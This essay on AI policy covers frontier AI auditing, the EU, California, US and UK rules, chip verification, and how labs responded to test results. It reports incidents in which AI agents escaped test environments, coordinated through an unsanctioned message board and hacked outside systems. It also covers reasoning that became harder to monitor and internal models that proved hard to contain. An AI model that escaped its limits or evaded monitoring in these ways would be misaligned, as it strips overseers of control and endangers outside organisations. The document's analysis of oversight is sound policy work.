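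Better access would not have fixed Anthropic's staff survey, whose lowest answer was "under 50%". Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are talking about verifying and auditing too early. Companies rarely make claims about risk that are standardised enough for anyone to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. These problems are a good reason to publish evidence as well as auditors' verdicts, but a weaker reason to delay audits, since METR's review helped show how Anthropic could make its claims more precise. For example, METR suggested that the next survey let staff choose "under 1%" or give any percentage.

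### Who chooses the auditor?

Auditors can depend on a company even if it does not pay them. In early 2026 METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, and had access to the companies' most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

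The companies had no right to approve the published report, but any of them could have left the project without METR disclosing it, so a reader cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. METR says that it needs good relationships with companies and that this affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but it would be better if auditors did not have to worry about whether a company would invite them back.

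Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked at how other industries deal with this. They compared nine systems of oversight, mostly in the United States:

- approval of civil aircraft, radio devices and medical software;
- cybersecurity checks on nuclear plants, electricity networks and government contractors;
- audits of company accounts, and monitoring of the risks of financial products;
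- audits of large online platforms.

They distinguish auditors by who selects them.

| Auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government body | Answers to the public and can have legal powers of access | Slow to expand |
| Private auditor that the government appoints | Gains future work by doing a good job | Slow tendering, and may lack security clearance |
| Private auditor that the company selects | Flexible and quick to hire | Gains future work by being lenient |
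| The company's own staff | Already have access | Share the company's interests |

Governments tended to do more of the auditing themselves when the risks were serious and hard to measure, when checking was expensive, and when auditors had to see sensitive information. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies judge the evidence and share the work of collecting it with the plants' staff.

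Stein and colleagues recommend a similar division for AI. Government bodies would be directly involved in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's internals, while private auditors could handle black-box tests and checks on security and management, under public supervision. A large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of government staff for this. Proposals to place government evaluators inside companies rest on similar reasoning.

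Stein and colleagues describe what governments do but did not measure which systems work best. They assume oversight works when the type of auditor suits the industry. The pattern could also have other causes, such as an industry's age or political influence, and they compared only nine cases. But the incentive they describe for company-selected auditors is clear. If an auditor charges a lab $1 million a year and hopes to keep the contract for five years, a harsh first report puts $4 million of future fees at risk.

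Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal tools but kept the right to require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic says evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that these fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

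Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, may request an outside review of the company's August risk report. It had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. An auditor chosen by the trust would have less reason to please the executives, although the trust is still part of the company's structure.

### California's two laws on auditors

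California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on September 9, 2026. SB 813 sets up a system for recognising expert auditors, and AB 1405 regulates auditors more generally.

The text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. They may accept payment at market rates from the company they assess, but the payment cannot depend on the result. That rule prevents a company from buying a particular verdict, but an auditor may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from another source at level 3 and above.

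AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers, and people can report misconduct to the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months after the audit before joining the company. Lawmakers dropped that rule, although Brundage and colleagues consider such waiting periods an important safeguard.

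SB 813 explicitly leaves developers free not to hire an auditor, and AB 1405 places its duties on auditors. The laws may therefore improve the quality of audits without increasing their number. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the original bill would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified. That would have given labs a strong incentive to seek certification, but also encouraged them to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit counts as relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it.

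Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws are a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement. Anthropic went further in June and proposed requiring developers to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and could publish criticisms freely, apart from confidential details, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The developer would still choose the evaluator.

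### Can governments check the chips?

Two labs, or two rival governments, might agree not to train models above a certain size. Neither would take the other's word for it or want the other's auditors reading its research. Checks on computing hardware might show how much computing power each side used, and for what kind of work, while revealing much less about its discoveries.

Governments have little of this ability now, because they still rely on the figures that companies report. Better checks could take three forms.

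| Check | What it could prove | What it could miss | State of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records and inspections | How many chips a data centre has | Chips in places nobody declared | Possible with ordinary record-keeping, if companies give inspectors access |
| Location checks | That a chip is within a certain distance of a trusted computer | What the chip is doing | Simple in principle, but hard to secure against cheating |
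| Workload checks | That a training run happened as described | Work on undeclared chips | Mostly research |

*Chip records* are the simplest thing to check. Inspectors compare the serial numbers of the chips a manufacturer sold with those they find in a data centre. If a company bought 100,000 chips and can show only 90,000, it has to account for the other 10,000. The method fails if someone made chips secretly or bought them through a middleman who kept no records.

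*Location checks* use the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A slow reply proves very little, because the network may be busy. If somebody extracts the secret key, another device near the trusted computer can answer in the chip's place.

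*Workload checks* are meant to establish what the chips did. In one approach, a company saves copies of a model at regular points during training. An auditor picks some of the intervals between copies at random, repeats that part of the training and checks whether the result matches. If a company faked 20% of the intervals, repeating ten of them would give an 89% chance of catching at least one fake (1 − 0.8^10). With 1,000 intervals, this would take only 1% of the original computation. The auditor has to allow for small mismatches because chips can round numbers differently. The auditor also needs the training data and the model, and so learns far more than from a count of chips, unless the check runs on a secure computer that both sides trust.

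A chip can also sign a statement about the software it is running, which is called attestation. This reveals less, but it isn't reliable if the country that made the chip built in a flaw or the country that owns it tampered with it. Because either might have happened, Brundage and colleagues have inspectors take apart a sample of chips at level 4, which destroys them. If 1% of the chips had been altered, inspectors would have to destroy about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would cost $9 million, more than the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the whole audit.

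None of these checks is enough alone. Repeating parts of a training run can show that a company described that run correctly, but can't rule out other runs. A chip count shows how much computing power is available, but not how it was used. The checks are much stronger together, because inspectors can subtract the work they have checked from the total the chips could have done. They would also have to account for the computing power used to run finished models.

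Brundage and colleagues think that level 4 audits may eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the US and China. These audits would add logs that reveal tampering, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers who report undeclared chips. In January 2026 they thought such audits might be ready by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they called the date uncertain.

An agreement with a generous limit could start with less inspection. If breaking the limit would take 50,000 chips for several months, inspectors only need to count the chips in the largest data centres and ask for an explanation of any large block of time missing from the records. They do not need to find every missing chip or understand every small job. The limit would become harder to enforce as training methods improved, because training a dangerous model would take fewer chips and be easier to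 hide.

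## Which laws and agencies use this evidence, and can they act on it?

Governments mostly rely on documents that companies write and tests that companies agree to. No law in force provides for inspections to count a frontier lab's chips, and few governments could stop a release if the test results were bad.

| Regime | Evidence required | Who checks it | Does it bind before release or inside the lab? | Can anyone stop the model? |
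|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test results, risk assessments, incident reports | The AI Office, which can run its own tests | Partly, though the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market | Yes, the Commission can have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| California's SB 53 (New York and Illinois have similar laws) | A public safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general can sue | Yes, but mainly by holding a company to its own framework | No |
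| US Executive Order 14409 | Results on a classified test of cyber capability | National security agencies | No, companies choose whether to give early access | Not under the order |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Companies police themselves | The administration has not said | No | No |
| United Kingdom | None | AISI, when companies let it | No | No |

Suppose a government tester finds, a week before launch, that a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. The company wants to release it anyway. The European Commission could demand documents and eventually order the company to keep the model off the European market. California could check whether the company had promised to hold back such a model, and sue if it broke that promise. The American order would not help, because its threshold concerns cyberattacks. In Britain, AISI could warn the company, and ministers could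 ask it to wait.

### The European Union

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Martino Lena lists three powers, which it would normally use in this order:

1. *Demanding documents (Article 91).* The AI Office can require a company to hand over test results and other technical records.
2. *Evaluating the model (Article 92).* If the documents do not settle whether the company is complying, or if the Office suspects a serious risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can ask for access through the company's programming interface, or for the source code.
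3. *Requesting measures (Article 93).* The Commission can tell the company to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores it.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of €50 billion, that would be €1.5 billion. If breaking a rule would earn the lab €500 million, the fine alone would deter it only if the lab thought it had more than a one in three chance of paying in full. Losing the European market could cost much more, so the power to withdraw a model is probably the bigger deterrent.

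The Office has more trouble deciding what to object to. Martino Lena argues that it is enforcing "definitions it has little power over", because companies still largely choose the criteria they must then justify. For example, OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, treating alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further loss. The Office can demand the documents behind that decision, but no rule specifies how well people must be able to monitor a model. If the Office disagreed with OpenAI, it would have to test the model itself to show that the risk was serious. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs, which would improve the Office's access but would not settle how much monitoring is enough.

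The powers may soon get their first serious use. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. An investigation would show how quickly the Office can get records from a lab that has reason to be defensive. It would also test whether the Act covers accidents like these, which happened during testing.

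### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 leaves most technical decisions to companies and requires them to disclose what they decide. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and publish the evidence behind it because they have most of the expertise. Government bodies then verify what the companies say.

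So far, SB 53 relies much more on developers' own reports than on verification. A large developer has to publish a framework, follow it, and release a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model. It must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but it does not have to use any. The law gives the state no power to test a model itself. If a model stayed below a threshold only because the company's testers gave it too few tokens, the Office of Emergency Services would have to spot the problem from the paperwork.

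SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. The other two categories are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls. Such deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

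The incident at OpenAI in July shows how much California's definition of a reportable incident could leave out. According to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from a House of Commons committee chair, several agents got past their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Because nobody was hurt, a company in OpenAI's position might have to report such an incident in California only if its agents had also deceived it. Ziosi and colleagues say that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Widening the definition would be an obvious place to start.

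The penalty is also small. California can fine a lab at most $1 million per violation, which a lab with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about every ten minutes. The law probably works better through embarrassment, since customers and investors would learn from a lawsuit by the attorney general that the company had broken its own safety rules.

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. When several states have similar rules, a company can write one framework for all of them, which keeps compliance costs down. But states can also copy gaps in SB 53, such as the lack of any power to stop a release.

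### Washington's classified test

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It set up a process for finding models that are unusually good at cyberattacks, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A small group of national security officials builds a classified set of tests and a classified threshold.
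2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach the threshold. These become "covered frontier models".
3. Participating developers are asked to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners".
4. The trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get to use the model early, presumably so that they can repair their defences.

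*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finished the test framework by its August deadline and that labs may decline to take part.

Keeping the threshold secret prevents labs from training a model to score just below it. But outside researchers cannot check whether the tests use a realistic token budget or whether their tasks resemble real attacks. The NSA director helps set the standard and also judges models against it, so a mistake in the standard could easily go unnoticed. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to serve as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on the developers for money. The Federation also wants published criteria for choosing trusted partners, since outsiders cannot currently tell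 why one company qualifies and another does not.

Independent assessors would make the test more accurate, but the order still wouldn't require anyone to act on the result. The window is also short. The EU's Code of Practice gives testers at least 20 business days for most evaluations, or about 28 calendar days. An agency that took that long would have at most two days left to discuss the findings with the company.

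The White House Accord, a voluntary safety pact from September, is even vaguer. Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" after reports that AI systems had eluded their makers' control. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies. The Biden administration also relied on voluntary promises.

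### The condition of CAISSI

A voluntary system needs a tester that companies and the public both take seriously. CAISSI was supposed to be that tester in the United States, but by November 2026 it was in poor shape.

CAISSI's director was hired in April and fired within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has also been serving as acting director. The centre gets $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and less than half of the roughly $25 million that one estimate gives for a lab's internal testing. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one company it tests does not see it as a threat.

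CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its parent institute, NIST, still issues general guidance, but the public would need results for named models to put pressure on a company. CAISI cannot order a lab to do anything, so a lab that receives a bad result in private can carry on unchanged. If the result were published, the lab would have to explain it.

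Secrecy can be justified. A detailed report on how a model broke into a system might help criminals do the same. But CAISSI could publish the verdict without the method, as long as it named the model, the token budget and the level of danger it found.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites an earlier story in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier.

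Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. They may be right about the money, and a president who hears about a dangerous model directly might act sooner. But outsiders could not tell whether the centre had found nothing alarming or had kept its findings private. When CAISI published its results, other testers could at least compare them with their own.

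One inexpensive protection would be a legal duty to publish a short summary of every evaluation within, say, 60 days, with cuts only for security. To suppress a finding, the White House would then have to break the law or claim a security reason that congressional committees could examine in private. The Associated Press story compares CAISSI with the federal car safety agency, which runs crash tests, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. Car makers cannot use a good relationship with the president to suppress a bad crash test result.

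### Three federal bills

Members of Congress have made three major proposals, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
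| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harm to third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Any of these proposals would supply the power the federal system lacks. But a regulator that has to approve every advanced model needs far more staff and stability than CAISI has now, and the new regulator would sit in the same department. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. In that time, models' time horizons on cyber tasks would grow about 14-fold at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026.

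### Britain has testers but no regulator

Unlike California, the UK has one of the world's most experienced government testing bodies, AISI, but no frontier AI law for it to apply. AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it has also found dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released.

Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, identifies ten gaps in the British system. They fit the four points of comparison fairly neatly:

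- *Evidence.* The UK has no definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds, no requirement for safety evidence before release, no mandatory incident reporting, and too little protection for whistleblowers.
- *Checking.* AISI has no statutory right of access to models, and nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
- *Reach inside the lab.* Controls on training, containment and internal use are insufficient.
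- *Power to stop.* The government cannot restrict or halt deployment. Safeguards for irreversible releases are weak, and so are the rules on liability and redress.

The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. This is its most important criticism, because cooperation is easy when both sides agree. Access is not guaranteed either, as Anthropic showed by withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

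The government has generally held that regulators should deal with AI where people use it. In a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) applied this to "the vast majority of AI systems" and described AISI's job as building evidence to inform government decisions. The approach makes sense for a diagnostic tool in a hospital, because a health regulator already knows what a bad diagnosis looks like and can inspect the hospital. It does not work when somebody uses a general chatbot to make a pathogen at home, because no sector regulator oversees that use, and by the time anybody finds out about it, it is too late to act effectively.

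In an earlier reply to a parliamentary committee, the government agreed that AI-specific legislation was needed. It said it would soon consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models and would put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By November 2026 the UK still had no such framework.

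Pressure for a law grew during the autumn. In the September 4 letter about the Hugging Face incident, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for new legislation and a single AI regulator. AISI's warning to the prime minister came at the end of November.

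Burnham responded mostly with money and diplomacy. The Prime Minister's Office said the budget had put another £500 million towards testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham also wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks and developers would report incidents quickly.

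A separate British bill on cyber security would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an AI agent broke into a British hospital's systems, the hospital might have a day to report it, but the lab that built the agent would have no equivalent duty. Extending the duty to developers would close one of the committee's ten gaps without requiring agreement on a capability threshold.

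A British law would have limits, since companies based in the US and China build most of the leading models. Parliament could ban a company from selling an untested model in Britain, but it could not easily stop the company from training one in California. Britain also has less leverage because its market is small. If testing there took six weeks, a lab might launch in Britain six weeks later than elsewhere.

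Some people in government may also worry that companies would tell AISI less if it could punish them. That is a reason to give the powers to a regulator instead. The regulator could order a test and decide how to respond to the result, while AISI ran the test and kept its technical relationship with the labs. The labs might still become more guarded, knowing that the regulator would see bad results, but Mythos 5.1 suggests that their goodwill was already running out.

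### Models that stay inside the lab

A rule that takes effect only when a model is released does not cover dangerous models that companies keep internal. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 24, 2026) reports that both companies hold internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

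If labs kept their strongest models to themselves, a regulator that waited for a release could wait indefinitely. Even an ordinary delay matters. If a lab finishes a model in January, uses it for its own research until July, and then releases it, a rule that gives outsiders 30 days before release applies only from June, after the lab has used the model for five months. By then the lab probably has a better one. On AISI's February trend, time horizons on cyber tasks more than double in six months.

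It is unclear how far the EU's AI Act covers models that a company uses internally. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Its preamble adds that a model is not considered on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption means the Act does not cover the agents' escapes, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

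The Commission has some counterarguments. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends, so at least one duty can apply before a model is released. Companies that signed the Code of Practice also agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life. A lab that uses an internal model to write the software its customers rely on may struggle to argue that the model is not essential to its products. None of this clearly covers a model that does only research, the use that most worries people who fear AI could take over its own improvement.

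California requires a company's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight, and the state receives summaries of the company's assessments. Summaries provide limited evidence, and METR found that even a full risk report from Anthropic did not by itself contain enough evidence to support the report's conclusion. But California's officials have a legal right to some information about models that are not for sale. Executive Order 14409 gives no comparable right, because its 30 days are counted back from a model's first release to trusted partners.

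Lawmakers who wanted to cover internal models could tie duties to events inside the lab:

| Event that triggers a duty | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The start of a very large training run | Easy to define in advance | Nobody can test the model yet |
| The first use of the model for real work by staff | Comes before most internal risk | Labs could call almost anything an experiment |
| Giving the model access to the internet or to important code | Closely tied to the danger of escape | Inspectors need good records to check it |
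| A test result near a dangerous threshold | Targets the most dangerous models | Depends on the company testing early and honestly |

A sensible law would probably require notification at the first event and a proper assessment at the second. It would also need someone inside the company who could tell whether the assessment took place, which is the strongest argument for the embedded government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act draft. The MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release would not, by itself, affect a model that a lab never planned to release.

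### Should governments wait for better evidence?

Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that governments acting early may entrench rules that do not work. If they wait for clear evidence, society may be exposed to serious harm.

Regulating too early and regulating too late are both real dangers, but they differ in how easily a government can recover. The EU's compute threshold is an early rule that has become outdated, but the Commission can change the number, and the damage so far is mainly unnecessary paperwork. A government that acts too late to prevent a pandemic can't reverse it. However, a bad rule is often harder to remove than it looks, because companies build departments around it and officials get used to it.

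SB 53 is meant to reduce the dilemma by requiring disclosure now, so that legislators have better evidence when they consider stronger rules. This seems right as a first step. Disclosure is cheap, and it is useful under almost any later policy. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the law should not be the last word, and say that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models and respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. (Some of the people behind the report have since moved closer to its subject. One of its writers now works at Anthropic, one adviser at OpenAI, and another writer at the state office that receives the companies' reports.)

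Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are more suspicious of calls for evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they argue that setting the standard of proof too high leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to document. They note that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation and protect their business. They still want governments to use evidence, and they want the first rules to produce it by making companies and governments look for risks and share what they find.

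That is close to the case for SB 53, so the two positions disagree less than they appear to. The argument from history is weaker than it sounds, because industries have also called for more evidence about dangers that turned out to be small, and those cases are rarely studied. But the incentive it describes clearly applies to AI. The company that built a model usually has the best evidence about its dangers, and if it benefits from delay, it can prolong the uncertainty by keeping testers out. A company's call for more evidence therefore deserves more weight if the company also gives testers access to the model.

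One can also ask people who want to wait which result would change their minds. AI agents have already attacked real organisations without permission several times, so a legislator who set that as the condition for a law would find it already met. If no result would be enough, more research will not resolve the disagreement.

A legislature could make this harder to avoid by deciding in advance what a finding will lead to. For example, a state could require disclosure now and also pass a rule that takes effect 60 days after two approved testers find that any model gives beginners substantial help with a pathogen. Companies would then need permission to release models at that level. Legislators could cancel the rule during those 60 days if they thought the tests were wrong. They might well choose the wrong trigger, since the measurements are still poor, but an expiry date would limit the damage.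 The advantage is that companies would have to persuade the legislature to stop the rule, instead of everyone else having to persuade it to act, as they do now.

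## Have test results changed what companies did?

A rule that imposes duties on companies based on test results works only if the companies respond to those results. Long before AI, seismographs, crash tests and exhaust measurements changed the behavior of unwilling governments or companies, but only under certain conditions.

### Seismographs and the nuclear test bans

In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could verify a nuclear test ban. They concluded that 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships could monitor a ban on explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. American underground tests that October produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so the network would confuse more explosions with earthquakes.

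Site inspections could have settled doubtful cases, but the United States wanted at least seven a year and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them fairly easily, but left underground tests legal.

The United States meanwhile paid for a large programme of seismological research, including a network of about 120 standardised stations in some 60 countries. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American officials later accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit, partly because they had calibrated their estimates on explosions in Nevada. The rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better, so an explosion of the same size looked larger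 there. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's site, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

Seismic waves cross borders, so each country could measure its rival's nuclear tests without permission. As measurement improved, negotiators could confidently ban more kinds of tests, but governments still had to want a ban. A treaty against all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, with plans for 337 monitoring facilities, but it is still not in force because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. AI evaluators start from a worse position because a training run sends out no signal that a rival could use to measure what the model can do.

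### Crash tests and the Rover 100

Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing programme, published its first results in February 1997. It had crashed seven small cars at 64 km/h, faster than the 56 km/h in the legal test Europe was about to introduce. The Rover 100 got one star for protecting the people inside. In July the Volvo S40 earned four stars, which carmakers had complained no car could do because the criteria were so severe.

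Sales of the Rover 100 fell sharply, and Rover stopped making it before the end of the year. The design dated from 1980, so the test probably only made Rover drop the car sooner. Volvo had launched the S40 before the first results came out, so its four stars show that the standard was achievable but aren't evidence that the tests changed the car. The better evidence of an effect is that five stars became common after a Renault became the first car to earn them in 2001.

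Euro NCAP's crash tests worked because every carmaker faced the same test, buyers could understand the score, and those buyers were also the people who would get hurt. Euro NCAP scored pedestrian protection too, but carmakers improved those scores much more slowly. The EU passed a law on pedestrian protection in 2003, and in 2009 Euro NCAP made the pedestrian score part of a car's overall rating, so a carmaker could no longer advertise five stars while neglecting pedestrians. Catastrophic risk from AI is much more like the pedestrian case, because it also threatens people who didn't buy the product.

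### Diesel cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and to run their pollution controls fully only during those tests. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, published measurements taken on the road with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times.

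Volkswagen blamed the measurements on technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but California's regulator tested the repaired cars and still found too much pollution. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The deception affected about 11 million cars worldwide.

European Commission researchers reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted several times the legal limit on the road, but no enforcement comparable to the American response followed. Researchers in the United States had a similar finding, and a regulator there could withhold approval that Volkswagen needed. Europe began requiring road tests for new models in 2017.

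### Nine decisions at AI companies

The table below shows, for each AI case, what was measured, who measured it, whose rule applied, what changed, and whether product safety concerns alone would have led to the same action. The last column is a judgment, because nobody can rerun these decisions without the test.

| Decision | What was measured, and by whom | Whose rule | What changed | Would product safety have been enough? |
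|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3, May 2025 | Help with biological and similar weapons, by Anthropic | Anthropic's policy | New filters and tighter security | Probably not |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Security flaws, by CAISI | Voluntary agreement | Repair within one business day | Almost certainly |
| Biological safeguards, 2025 | Ways round the filters, by AISI and CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Stronger filters | Probably not |
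| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Skill at finding software flaws, by Anthropic | Anthropic's choice | No general release | In part |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | A way round the filters, by Amazon | US export controls | Withdrawal for 19 days and a new filter | No |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Cyber ability, by CAISI | Government request | Release to selected partners first | No |
| Astra, August and September 2026 | Skill at attacking well-defended systems, by OpenAI | OpenAI's policy | Delay, new safeguards, limited access | In part |
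| OpenAI's first pause, from July 2026 | An attack by its own agents | OpenAI's choice | Two weeks without some training | In part |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | An escape that monitoring caught | OpenAI's choice | 11 days without frontier training | In part |

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's framework had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On May 22, 2025, the company activated that level's protections, called ASL-3, for its new model Claude Opus 4, according to ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*.

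In one of Anthropic's trials, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but not that it had done so.

The most visible protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic also vets customers who need unfiltered answers, pays people who report universal jailbreaks (techniques that unlock a range of forbidden answers), and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked passwords.

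No law required any of this. Commercial pressure would probably have produced some of it, since no company wants bad publicity from its chatbot being linked to a biological attack. But customers gain nothing when Anthropic monitors black markets, and the filters annoy biologists by blocking legitimate questions. Under the framework, Anthropic had also committed to having the protections in place before it released such a model, whereas a company concerned only with product safety could have waited for a scandal before adding the filters.

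### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, six weeks after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's large increase in capabilities. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

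The company gave a group of partners, including Amazon Web Services, access to the model so that they could fix their software before other companies' models caught up. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company also published a 244-page account of the model, its first for a model without a commercial release.

This is good evidence that a company can hold back a valuable product because of a test result, even when no outside rule requires it. But product safety explains part of the decision. Anthropic's customers run the operating systems and browsers that the model could break into, and a wave of attacks would have badly hurt its business. The partners also got a useful tool, and Anthropic got a reputation for restraint. A model with an equally large jump in ability to help with pathogens would be a harder test, since few customers would pay to use that ability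 defensively.

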